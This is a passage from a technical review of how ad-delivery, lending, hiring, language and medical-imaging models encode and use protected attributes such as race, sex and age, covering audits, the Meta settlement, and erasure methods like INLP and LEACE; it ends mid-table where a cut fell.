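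Facebook does not report the race or politics of the people who see an ad, so the researchers estimated these from each audience's overlap with voter lists. For example, they used 10,000 White voters as the source for an audience and kept a separate list of 900,000 White voters for measurement. Facebook's ad interface estimated that the audience could reach 397,000 people in North Carolina, or 360,000 if the advertiser excluded everyone on the larger list, so about 37,000 people in the audience were on that list. The interface estimated the whole list's reach at 81,000, so the audience included about 46% of the people on it who could be reached. The researchers repeated the exclusion with a list of Black voters for comparison.

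| Source audience | What the figures measure | Lookalike | Special Ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women only | Women among people shown the ad | 96% | 91% |
| Men only | Men among people shown the ad | over 99% | over 95% |
| Black voters | Share of the Black list / White list included | 61% / 16% | 62% / 12% |
| White voters | Share of the White list / Black list included | 42% / 17% | 36% / 10% |
| Democrats | Share of the Democratic list / Republican list included | 52% / 32% | 42% / 26% |
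| Republicans | Share of the Republican list / Democratic list included | 50% / 28% | 47% / 25% |

Age followed the same pattern. Both tools produced audiences with an average age of about 22 from a source of 18- to 24-year-olds, and between 57 and 63 from a source of people over 65.

It is unclear whether the Lookalike or the Special Ad audiences were more skewed by race. Sapiezynski and colleagues describe the Special Ad audiences as perhaps slightly less skewed, but in the table, the Special Ad audience built from Black voters included people on the Black list at 5.1 times the rate of people on the White list, compared with 3.8 times for the Lookalike audience. When the researchers repeated the test with 20 new source lists for each race, the skew was a little smaller in the Special Ad audiences. There was less reason to expect an improvement for race, because it was not among the fields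 that Facebook agreed to ignore, and the change removed only proxies for it, such as ZIP code and school.

The race and politics figures cover a small part of each audience. In the worked example, the 37,000 matched voters were less than a tenth of the people the ad could reach, and the race of most of the others was unknown. The sex and age figures have a different weakness. They describe who saw the ad, which also depends on which members of the audience Facebook chose to show it to. When a Lookalike audience was built from equal numbers of men and women, about 70% of those who saw the search ad were men. When the researchers sent job ads to a single, roughly balanced Special Ad audience, 72% of those who saw the supermarket jobs were women and 66% of those who saw the artificial intelligence jobs were men. Facebook's selection should affect both tools about equally, so comparing them is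 more reliable than using either figure alone.

The test is also easier than it looks, because when every person in the source is a woman, finding similar people amounts to predicting a label identical to sex. Premise 4 is therefore false. The result shows that people's behaviour on Facebook reveals their sex well enough for a model to infer it without the gender field, but not that the model would learn sex when sex was not useful for the task.

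Employers are unlikely to upload a list of only women, but many have a mostly male workforce. The researchers imitated such an employer by generating every @fb.com address with two to five letters before the @ sign. Facebook matched about 11,000 of these addresses to accounts. The researchers built a Special Ad audience from these apparent Facebook employees and sent it a job-search ad. Men made up 88% of the people who saw the ad, compared with 54% for an audience built from random American phone numbers. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48%, compared with 15%.

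Sapiezynski and colleagues criticize the settlement's remedy, but they do not think that Facebook broke the settlement or built the tool incorrectly. They also criticize a rule that the US housing department proposed in August 2019. The rule would have let a company defend a model against a discrimination claim by showing that none of its inputs was a close proxy for a protected group and that the model predicted something legitimate, such as credit risk. A model that relied on many weak proxies, like the 25 websites, could pass that test because no single input would be a close proxy.

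### Measuring race in order to correct for it

The Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, in June 2022. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* page, the complaint alleged that the algorithms choosing who saw housing ads relied partly on protected characteristics. The parties settled within days, so no court ruled on the allegation. Meta stopped using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads, paid the maximum penalty of $115,054 and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System. In January 2023, the Justice Department announced that the parties had agreed on targets for the system, which would be under court oversight until June 27, 2026.

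The new approach reverses the old one. Meta now measures the sex and race of the people who see a housing ad and adjusts its delivery if the mix is wrong. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how. For each group, Meta calculates an eligible ratio, which is the group's share of all the ads that people in the target audience saw over the past 30 days. It compares this with the delivery ratio, the group's share of the showings of this particular ad. The variance is

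½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|,

summed over the groups. If men have an eligible ratio of 50% but receive 40% of an ad's showings, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, and Meta would have to move a tenth of the showings from women to men. For housing ads with at least 1,000 showings, the targets require a variance of no more than 10% by sex for 91.7% of ads, and by race for 81%.

Meta takes users' sex from their profiles but has to estimate their race from surnames and ZIP codes. The new system therefore needs ZIP codes to detect discrimination, although Meta had excluded them from Special Ad Audiences to prevent it.

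When an ad's variance is too high, a machine learning module raises or lowers the ad's bid for particular viewers. Its inputs are the latest variance and an embedding that summarises the viewer, but not the viewer's sex or race. Lipton and colleagues' hiring model similarly had to equalise hiring rates without sex as an input, and it used hair length instead. If the embedding held no information about sex or race, the module could do little to direct higher bids to the under-represented group. If the module does reduce the variance, that is therefore indirect evidence that Meta's embeddings encode these attributes, though a probe would test this more directly.

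Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by running the same ad with and without it. Meta requires advertisers to declare housing ads, which switches the system on, so real housing ads could not be run without it. The researchers instead used six other ads, including ones for a hair product, golf and two universities, and declared one copy of each to be a housing ad. Each copy had a $20 budget, ran for 24 hours and went to an audience of North Carolina voters balanced by race and sex. They tested each ad on three audiences, separately for race and for sex, which gave 36 pairs.

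Without the system, racial variance was above 10% in all 18 pairs that measured race. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Variance by sex was already below 5% without the system in 15 of the 18 pairs, so there was less to correct.

These figures rest on a partly circular estimate. Outsiders cannot see Meta's eligible ratios, so the researchers estimated them from the average delivery ratio of the ads that ran with the system on. Those ads' delivery ratios would tend to be close to their own average whatever the eligible ratios were. The test shows that the system gives very different ads audiences with a similar racial mix, but it is weaker evidence that this is the mix the settlement requires.

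With the correction on, ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and each person reached cost the advertiser 12% more. In four of six tests with the hair-product ad, fewer people in both groups saw it. The settlement allows this because it measures delivery by showings instead of people. An ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as delivered equally to men and women. The settlement also gives every ad equal weight, so a company could leave the largest ones uncorrected. In a sample of almost 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all showings.

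Meta has voluntarily extended the system to employment and credit ads, where it appears to have less effect than on housing ads. Black users received 60–65% of the showings of the hair-product ad without the system, 55–60% when the researchers declared it an employment or credit ad, and 43–44% when they declared it a housing ad.

The researchers also divided the budget equally among Black men, Black women, White men and White women, with a separate campaign for each. For the same total budget, this usually reached more people in every group than Meta's system did. In this test, using group membership openly was cheaper than correcting for it through a module without access to it.

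### Flexibility and triangulation in mortgage lending

When a lender replaces a simple statistical model with machine learning, minority borrowers may fare worse for either of two reasons. The new model may reconstruct race from the permitted inputs, or it may find patterns in income and credit history that would predict default whatever the borrower's race. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) call the first triangulation and the second flexibility, and try to measure each.

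A flexible model can predict a higher risk of default for Black borrowers than a straight line fitted to the same data, through either flexibility or triangulation. In a case of flexibility, the risk of default rises sharply at both extremes of some input, and race makes no further difference. The flexible model finds this pattern and the straight line misses it, so Black borrowers' predicted risk goes up if they are more often at the extremes. In a case of triangulation, the input itself has no effect on default, but Black borrowers default more often and are again more common at the extremes. The straight line finds nothing because the input has no linear correlation with race, while the flexible model assigns more risk to the extremes because Black borrowers are more common there. The flexible model's scores could look identical in the two cases.

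One study used data on 9.4 million American mortgages from 2009 to 2013 to predict which borrowers would fall at least 90 days behind within three years. It compared logistic regression, the traditional method, with a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Neither model used the borrower's race. In an article for VoxEU, an economics site, the researchers report that the random forest rated about 65% of White and Asian borrowers as less risky than logistic regression did, compared with only about half of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

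To separate the two explanations, Fuster and colleagues added race to the models as an input. A model cannot gain more from reconstructing race than from being given it, so the gain from adding race to the simple model limits how much triangulation could contribute. They measured the total improvement from the simple model without race to the random forest with race, and calculated the share due to race. That share depends on whether race is added before or after the switch to the random forest. The figures below come from slides they presented in 2020.

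| Measure of accuracy | Race's share of the improvement, if added first | If added last |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 5.9% | 8.8% |
| Precision (how many predicted defaults are real) | 7.9% | 22.8% |
| Variation in default explained (R²) | 2.0% | 12.3% |

On every measure, most of the improvement came from flexibility. The highest estimate for race came from another version of the calculation that let the effect of each input differ between racial groups. In that version, race accounted for 31% of the gain in precision and about 8% of the gain on the other two measures.

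This is good evidence that reconstructing race was not the main reason the random forest was more accurate. It is weaker evidence about how much lending models rely on proxies in general, because the comparison covers only what the new method adds. When the researchers trained models to predict from the same inputs whether a borrower was Black or Hispanic, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.748 and the random forest 0.753. Since the old method could recover race almost as well as the new one, the traditional default model may already have relied on proxies, in which case adding race would improve it little. The calculation also measures accuracy rather than harm, and a change that matters a great deal to a small group can barely affect an average over millions of loans.

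In a simulation of a competitive market, the random forest raised the share of Black applicants who got a mortgage from 77.7% to 79.3%, but it also raised Black borrowers' average interest rate by about 0.04 percentage points. The average rate for White non-Hispanic borrowers fell slightly.

Regulators have paid more attention to single strong proxies. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest. The state alleged that the company's underwriting model had used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, and that this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Because the case was settled, no court ruled on the allegation.

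### Résumés without names

Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental hiring tool that rated job applicants from one to five stars. Its engineers had trained it on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and it marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon made the tool ignore these terms but could not be sure that it would not use other terms to discriminate.

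Employers now use language models to screen applicants, often after removing names. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested whether removing names is enough in Singapore. They wrote 100 résumés, each for a real job advertisement, and made 40 versions of each by adding languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman. Work history and qualifications stayed the same. They gave the résumés to 18 language models.

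When asked, the models identified ethnicity with F1 scores from 0.93 to 1.00 and gender with scores from 0.91 to 0.98. For Gemini 3 Flash, the researchers also removed the clues step by step. Its ethnicity predictions depended almost entirely on languages, and their F1 score fell from 0.97 to 0.13 when those were removed. It predicted gender from a combination of weak proxies.

| Clues left in the résumé | F1 for gender |
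|---|---|
| None | 0.47 |
| Languages | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.86 |
| Languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies | 0.98 |

The test résumés contained fairly obvious clues to ethnicity and gender, including volunteering at a mosque, classical Indian dance and baking. Human volunteers identified ethnicity perfectly and gender almost as well as the models did. Real résumés would often reveal less about either attribute.

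The models also treated the versions differently. In one test, the models compared each version with the same résumé without the added section, and the average win rates of the highest and lowest groups differed by 6.5 percentage points. In another, the models scored every résumé from 1 to 100, and the rates at which groups achieved the top score for a job differed by up to 6.3 percentage points. Résumés with Chinese and Caucasian clues generally ranked highest, and those with Malay and Indian clues lowest. In the scoring test, men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups.

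If the models had ignored the added details, every group would have reached the top score for every job, but the average was about 30%. Most of that shortfall affected all groups, so the models were reacting to irrelevant details in general as well as favouring some groups over others.

In a further test where only the stated language differed, all four models tested chose the Chinese version most often. This preference does not prove that the models acted on a guess about ethnicity, because a model might treat Mandarin as a useful skill in Singapore even though none of the jobs asked for a language.

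Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, came closer to showing whether models act on a guess about an applicant's race or gender, because some of the models they studied were open, which let them alter the representations. They first varied the applicant's name. With a simple prompt that warned against discrimination, the models invited Black and White applicants to interview at nearly the same rates. Adding a description of the employer, taken from Meta's careers page, produced a gap in interview rates of 6 to 9 percentage points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, despite the same warnings. Across all the tests, gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men.

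They then used anonymised résumés and added one line saying that the applicant belonged to a college's alumni network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or one where most students are White (Georgetown or Emory). The open models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges when, as before, the prompt included Meta's description. The colleges may also differ in prestige and region, so this gap alone does not show that the models were responding to race.

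The researchers therefore looked for race inside the models. Using a separate set of invented decisions about Black and White people, they averaged the representations for each group, took the difference and rescaled it to get a direction u with length 1. They then altered every representation v during screening:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) × u.

Here v · u is how far the representation v lies along the race direction u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the average is 3 for one group and 1 for the other, b is 2, and the edit sets v · u to 2 for every representation, leaving the rest of v unchanged. They did the same for gender.

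The edit reduced the gaps, including the one between colleges, to below 2.5 points. The direction came from data unrelated to these colleges, which suggests that the models had linked the college to race and used that link. This is stronger evidence than a difference in interview rates, although a direction learned from names and descriptions of people may also capture other things that the models associate with them, such as wealth. The edit had little effect on general ability, lowering scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 to 3.7 points depending on the model.

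Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed. The model's written reasoning never mentioned either attribute, so reading it would not have revealed their influence. Tan and colleagues found that asking for a short explanation slightly widened the average gap between groups, though the effect varied by model and was not statistically significant.

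The two studies found gender gaps in opposite directions, at least when Tan and colleagues' models scored résumés one at a time. The models, prompts and countries differed, so the results do not contradict each other. But an employer who knows only that a model can infer an applicant's group cannot predict which group it will favour.

### An unequal outcome from the wrong label

A model can also disadvantage a group without inferring who belongs to it. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Unlike most auditors, they could see the algorithm's inputs, its scores and data on the patients' health.

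Race was not an input, but Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. If the hospital had chosen equally sick Black and White patients at equal rates, the Black share of automatically enrolled patients would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The cause was the label, because the developers wanted to find patients with the greatest health needs but trained the algorithm to predict the cost of their care. American hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care. A low score could therefore predict a patient's costs accurately but be a poor measure of the patient's health.

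Obermeyer and colleagues confirmed this by training new models that differed only in the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Both models had the same inputs, so race was equally recoverable from them. The model trained on cost may have relied partly on inferred race, since race helps to predict cost among equally sick patients. But it could have produced much of the same gap from past spending alone.

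## Whether a model uses the attributes it encodes

The cost algorithm could disadvantage Black patients without inferring anyone's race. A model can also encode race without using it in any decision.

Suppose a disease model's representation has only two numbers, Z = (d, g). The first measures signs of disease, and the second is +1 for patients in one group and −1 for patients in the other. The head multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and predicts disease if the score is above zero. With weights (1, 0), the score is d, so the group makes no difference. With weights (1, 0.3), the score is d + 0.3g, so two patients with the same d but from different groups get scores 0.6 apart. If d is 0.2 for both, one scores 0.5 and is diagnosed, while the other scores −0.1 and is not. A probe can predict the group perfectly with either set of weights, because it uses only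 Z, which is the same in both cases.

In a real network, the weights are harder to interpret. Information about the group is spread over hundreds of numbers, many of which also encode information about disease, as in Glocker and colleagues' models. Researchers therefore have to test indirectly whether the model uses the group information.

### Comparing many models

If models use the attributes they encode, those that encode an attribute more strongly should treat groups less equally. To look for this pattern, Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained 3,456 networks on the Boston chest X-rays for *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), varying the condition, attribute, training method and settings. They used linear probes to measure how strongly each network encoded age, race and sex, and compared how often it missed illness in different groups. The gaps between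 age groups were as large as 30%.

Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The correlation between encoding strength and gap size was 0.82 for age in networks that judged whether an X-ray was clear, 0.71 for race in networks that detected pleural effusion, and 0.59 for sex in networks that detected pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Yang and colleagues conclude that the networks use demographic information as a shortcut, though they acknowledge that encoding alone does not imply use.

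The correlation has other possible explanations. A training setting might strengthen the encoding and separately widen the gap. A head with weights (1, 0) can also make more errors in one group, for example because the disease is less advanced in that group and harder to see.

Testing networks at other hospitals provides further evidence, because a shortcut should become unreliable where group and disease are related differently. Networks that were fair on the Boston X-rays were not consistently fair elsewhere. The correlation between the fairness gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was negative for five of the 16 combinations of condition and attribute, and weak for three more. Yang and colleagues then compared ways of choosing a network using only the Boston data. Choosing the network that encoded the attribute least led to smaller gaps elsewhere, on average, than choosing the one with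 the smallest gap in Boston.

One would expect this if the networks used what they encoded. But the evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ suggests. The comparison covered 42 combinations of dataset, condition and attribute, too few to produce such a small value, so the test probably treated 1,000 random resamples of those results as independent observations.

### Changing how strongly a model encodes age

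A more direct approach is to change the encoding and see whether fairness changes with it. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) took a network that detects pleural effusion and added a second head to predict age. They multiplied the second head's influence on the encoder by a chosen factor. A positive factor made the encoder represent age more strongly, and a negative one pushed it to remove age. They trained 125 networks, using 25 factors with five random starts for each.

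For each network, the researchers measured how accurately a linear predictor could estimate age from the frozen representation, and how steeply the error rates changed with age. They defined a shortcut as an effect of age that makes a model less fair without considerably improving its accuracy. They did not count every effect of age as a shortcut, because age is a real risk factor for many diseases.

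They repeated the test after dropping some patients from the training data to strengthen or remove the relationship between age and effusion. They also applied it to a network that recognises skin conditions, including acne. A positive correlation in the table means that networks that encoded age more strongly were less fair.

| Training data | Average age difference between people with and without the condition | Correlation between encoding and unfairness |
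|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | 3.1 years | 0.22 |
| Effusion, stronger link to age | 11.2 years | 0.67 |
| Effusion, balanced by age | about zero | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Acne | 18.6 years | 0.18 (not significant) |

A probe's score is a poor guide to whether a model uses an attribute. Brown and colleagues compared effusion networks from which they could estimate age about equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance differed by about 1.6% per decade of age in the networks trained on balanced data, and by about 47% in those trained on data with the stronger link.

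The acne network also encoded age strongly and was much less sensitive in older patients, but changing the encoding had no clear effect on fairness. Brown and colleagues suggest other possible causes of the lower sensitivity, such as the condition looking different in some groups. But the test result is weak evidence that the network did not use age, because the correlation of 0.18 was close to the 0.22 that counted as a shortcut in the original effusion data.

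In one test, networks that encoded race more strongly were less fair at detecting an enlarged heart, with a correlation of 0.47. Some were fairer than the original network and just as accurate.

Because the researchers controlled the encoding, this is stronger evidence than a correlation among networks that happened to differ. But removing age information from an encoder may also remove signs of disease that are related to age. The method also requires retraining the network many times. It can detect whether a training procedure produces a shortcut, but it can't measure how much a particular network relies on that shortcut.

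### Deleting the attribute from a trained model

Researchers can also delete the attribute from a trained model's representations, without retraining the model, and see whether its predictions change. Karvonen and Marks did this when they edited the race direction in hiring models. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues developed the approach in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) with BERT, the language model from the film-review test.

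They used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method that Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) had introduced in *Null It Out*. For an attribute with two values, INLP trains a linear probe and rescales its weights to get a direction u of length 1. It then removes that direction from every representation v:

v′ = v − (v · u) × u.

Removing the direction a linear probe uses to predict an attribute stops that probe from working, but a new one may succeed because models usually encode an attribute in several directions. Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP) therefore trains another probe, removes its direction, and repeats until no linear probe does better than the baseline.

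Elazar and colleagues deleted grammatical properties, rather than sensitive attributes, from BERT's representations and measured how often it still predicted the right word. Before any deletion, it was right about 94% of the time. Deleting any directions may damage a model, so they also tested deleting the same number of randomly chosen directions.

| Property | Probe's accuracy (baseline) | BERT's accuracy after deletion | After deleting random directions |
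|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Word's grammatical role | 76.0% (11.4%) | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |

BERT used the part-of-speech information it encoded, since deleting it lowered accuracy far more than deleting random directions did. BERT also encoded where phrases start but did not appear to use this, as its accuracy rose slightly after the deletion. The result for grammatical role is hard to interpret because INLP, the deletion method, removed 738 directions, and removing that many at random lowered accuracy almost as much. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no relationship with how much BERT's predictions depended on the property.

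In these tests, BERT's input included the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, deleting information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%. Deleting random directions instead lowered it to 57.3%. A model may therefore make slight use of an attribute in one task and none in another.

### The condition for linear erasure

INLP often removes more information than necessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection, based on the difference between two groups' average representations, prevented linear prediction of gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. It also disturbed the rest of the representation less.

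The reason is that the averages are all that matters to a linear probe. For an attribute with two values, no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess, under any convex loss such as cross-entropy, if and only if

E[Z | S = 1] = E[Z | S = 0].

If the average of Z is the same in both groups, so is the average of any linear score a · Z + c. Replacing every score with that average cannot increase a convex loss, so no linear probe does better than a constant guess. If the averages of Z differ, a probe can usually do better than a constant guess by giving a small weight to the difference.

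Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived a formula that meets this condition in one step. Let δ be the difference between the two groups' averages, μ the overall average, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in Z vary together. When Σ is invertible, the formula can be written as

r(z) = z − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

The formula moves each representation along the line between the two averages. The size of the move depends on z but not on the person's group, so the formula works even when the group is unrecorded. It changes the representations less, measured by average squared distance, than any other linear adjustment that equalises the averages.

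The guarantee covers only linear probes, and only the data used to calculate the averages, because the averages may differ slightly on new data. A nonlinear probe may still recover the attribute. Suppose one number is always 0 for one group, and is −1 or +1 equally often for the other. Both groups average zero, so the best linear probe gives everyone the same score, but checking whether the number is zero identifies everyone's group.

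### What chest X-ray models hold and what their heads need

*Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* compares the encoding of 24 patient attributes with their use in detecting ten findings. Kim and colleagues used linear regression to remove each attribute from the representations of six frozen encoders, then trained a new linear head to detect each finding and measured how much its AUC fell.

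| Attribute | Probe's AUC for the attribute | Average fall in AUC for findings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest of these attributes to decode but mattered least. The strength of an attribute's association with a finding explained about half the variation in these falls. For attributes with two values, encoding strength explained less than one additional percentage point. This supports premise 1 of the argument, that training keeps what reduces error, at least for the head, though the encoder still held plenty of information that the head did not need.

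But this test measures whether a head needs an attribute, not whether the original head used it. Suppose the original head has weights (1, 0.3) and the group signal g does not improve diagnosis. A new head trained without g would do just as well, so the test would find no dependence, even though the original head gave the two groups different scores.

Kim and colleagues also measured how much the AUC for findings varied between racial groups. Removing race changed the gap only from 0.071 to 0.070. But an AUC calculated within one group compares only patients who share the same g. Adding 0.3g to all their scores leaves their order unchanged, so weights of (1, 0) and (1, 0.3) give the same AUC within each group. The error rates at a shared cut-off can still differ greatly, so a test for this kind of use should compare them.

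### Erasure, diagnosis and membership inference

*Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) measured error rates before and after erasure. It also tested whether encoding demographics makes it easier to tell which patients' scans were in the training data. It used three frozen encoders: BiomedCLIP, trained on biomedical images and text; RAD-DINO, trained on X-rays; and DINOv2, a general-purpose image model.

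The researchers trained 200 heads to detect diseases for each main combination of encoder and head type. Some heads were linear, and others were small neural networks, which can learn nonlinear patterns. Each head was trained on a random half of 10,500 patients, so every patient was in the training data of 100 heads but not the other 100. If a patient's scores differed clearly between these two sets of heads, an attacker could infer whether a head had been trained on that patient's data.

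In the Stanford collection, the patients whose sex, race or age a probe could identify most confidently were not the easiest to recognise as members of the training set, as would be expected if encoding demographics exposed patients. Askari and Golnari ran 72 tests across different attributes, encoders and heads, adjusting for factors such as how many scans each patient had. No correlation was larger than 0.035 in either direction. All the 95% confidence intervals lay within ±0.1, which is better evidence of no meaningful relationship than a merely non-significant result.

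A second collection, from the US National Institutes of Health, gave the same result in 22 of 28 tests. The other six all tested age in neural-network heads trained for 30 passes through the data, and in those, patients whose age was easier to read were slightly less exposed.

Exposure depended far more on the head. With RAD-DINO on the Stanford data, membership inference had an average AUC of 0.907 against neural-network heads trained for 30 passes, but 0.694 against linear heads, which diagnosed disease just as well. In a smaller test, training the neural-network head for five passes also gave an AUC of 0.694. Patients with many findings or unusual scans tended to be more exposed, but these factors left most of the variation unexplained.

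Askari and Golnari then used LEACE to erase sex, race and age together from the Stanford representations, and trained new heads. They measured underdiagnosis, the share of patients with a finding for whom a head predicted "no finding". The gaps below are between younger patients and those aged 60 to 80, for the neural-network heads.

| | BiomedCLIP, before | BiomedCLIP, after | RAD-DINO, before | RAD-DINO, after |
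|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference, AUC | 0.698 | 0.700 | 0.907 | 0.913 |
| Underdiagnosis gap, under 40 | 16.7 points | 5.4 points | 13.6 points | 10.1 points |
| Underdiagnosis gap, 40 to 60 | 8.6 points | 3.5 points | 6.9 points | 5.1 points |

Erasure left membership inference almost unchanged but narrowed the age gaps. This suggests that the original heads used age, perhaps by giving young patients lower disease scores. That is consistent with Kim and colleagues' finding that removing age, heart failure and an irregular heartbeat together left age gaps in AUC unchanged. Lowering every young patient's score would cause a head to miss more illness among them without changing their order, and AUC within an age group depends only on that order.

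The benefit was uneven. With BiomedCLIP, patients aged 80 or over went from being underdiagnosed 2.7 points less often than the comparison group to 3.5 points more often. The gap between Black and White patients fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points, but the confidence interval for the change included zero. With RAD-DINO, that gap barely changed. The average AUC for disease fell by 0.01 to 0.02. The age results come from only three repetitions on one collection.

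The membership result should not reassure a patient who wants to keep their sex or race private, because attribute leakage is a separate risk. A linear probe on RAD-DINO could identify sex almost perfectly before erasure.

### Traces that survive deletion

Erasure also did not remove all the demographic information. On RAD-DINO, a neural-network probe identified sex with an AUC of 0.998 before erasure and 0.994 afterwards. Even a linear probe reached 0.683 after erasure, possibly because the researchers fitted LEACE to individual scans and then probed each patient's average. The membership figures did not change, so removing most of the linearly readable demographic information did not reduce the risk, but the experiment did not test the effect of removing all demographic information.

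The same problem affects Kim and colleagues' test. After they removed the attributes, a neural-network probe could still identify sex (AUC 0.97) and race (AUC 0.91). Their method may even have made some information easier to extract, because it used each patient's actual group to decide what to subtract. In *Oracle LEACE*, the research group EleutherAI warns of this risk for a similar method.

Suppose one number in the representation is always 0 or 1, with an average of 0.3 in one group and 0.6 in the other. A 1 is only a weak clue to someone's group. Subtracting each group's average makes both averages zero, but the first group's values become −0.3 and 0.7, while the second's become −0.6 and 0.4. The number is now enough to identify everyone's group, though a linear probe can't do so.

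Kim and colleagues checked whether their ranking depended on linear removal by repeating the test for five attributes with a nonlinear form of INLP. They compared the results with those from deleting random directions. Heart failure and age still mattered most, and sex and race least.

### Damage to signs of disease

Deletion can also make a head appear to use an attribute that it doesn't use. The earlier head with weights (1, 0) gives the group signal no weight. If the two groups are equally large but one has more disease, so that the average of d is 0.5 in that group and −0.5 in the other, LEACE changes (d, g) to (d − 0.5g, 0). Every patient's score then moves by half a point, because the deletion removes a real difference in disease between the groups along with the group signal.

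He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this problem is general when a two-valued attribute is related to the diagnosis. Let m₁ be the average representation of patients with the disease and m₀ that of patients without it. Suppose that after deletion no linear probe can read the attribute among patients with the same diagnosis, so that m₁ and m₀ are the same in both groups. If a share π₁ of one group and π₀ of the other have the disease, the difference between the groups' overall averages is

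(π₁ − π₀) × (m₁ − m₀).

LEACE makes this difference zero. Since π₁ and π₀ are unequal, m₁ must equal m₀, and a linear head can no longer detect the disease. If any linear disease signal survives, a linear probe must still be able to predict the attribute among patients with the same diagnosis. So if predictions change after deletion, the cause may be lost information about the disease, and if they don't change, the head may still have access to the attribute.

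He and colleagues found such a remnant in chest X-ray representations meant for detecting pneumothorax. The sensitive attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, which doctors often use to treat the condition. After they applied LEACE, an attack on all patients together identified tubes less well than a guess based on the diagnosis alone, which made the deletion appear to have worked. But among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker could still detect who had a tube.

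## What happens when the attribute is removed from the representation

LEACE edits a network's representations after training. Developers can also try to stop the encoder from learning to represent S by adding a penalty during training. Ordinary training does not penalize the encoder for keeping an attribute that isn't needed to predict the label.

### Training against a classifier

The usual approach is adversarial censoring. It trains an encoder E and a head C to predict the label, alongside a third network, the discriminator D, which predicts S from the representation. Song and Shmatikov write the objective as

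min over E and C, max over D, of the average of [γ × log D(s | E(x)) − log C(y | E(x))].

Here D(s | E(x)) is the discriminator's probability for the person's true group, and C(y | E(x)) is the head's probability for the true label. Training adjusts D to predict S better, and adjusts E and C to lower the whole expression. The term with C is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The term with D falls as the discriminator's predictions get worse, and γ sets the weight of that term.

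The best possible discriminator would have an average log-probability of −H(S | Z), which equals I(Z; S) − H(S). H(S) does not depend on the encoder. Against such a discriminator, and with the best possible head, training would therefore minimise

H(Y | Z) + γ × I(Z; S).

This resembles the information bottleneck, but it penalizes only information about S. In the example with two coin tosses, the penalty would now be γ higher for copying both tosses than for copying only the label, so premise 3 would hold.

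A real discriminator can only underestimate I(Z; S), the mutual information between the representation Z and the sensitive attribute S. Training can therefore reduce the penalty either by removing that information or by changing it into a form that this discriminator cannot detect. Training can also produce a discriminator that is confidently wrong. If it is wrong about a two-valued attribute every time, an attacker can still recover the attribute exactly by reversing its answers.

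### What a new classifier recovers

If a discriminator performs at chance, that shows only that one network could not predict the attribute at the end of one training run. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained text encoders against a discriminator and found that classifiers trained afterwards could still recover demographic attributes from the encoders' output.

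Song and Shmatikov tested censoring on the models from their overlearning study. Their attacker trained a new network of the same design as the discriminator. An earlier study had reported much less leakage, but it had used logistic regression, which is weaker than the discriminator it was supposed to check.

To try to recover the sensitive attribute S from censored representations, the attacker first trains a separate network to predict S from labelled inputs. The attacker then learns to convert each censored representation into that network's representation of the same input, and predicts S from the result.

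| Data and attribute | Task accuracy, before and after censoring | Guessing S | Predicting S before censoring | After censoring | With the recovery step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
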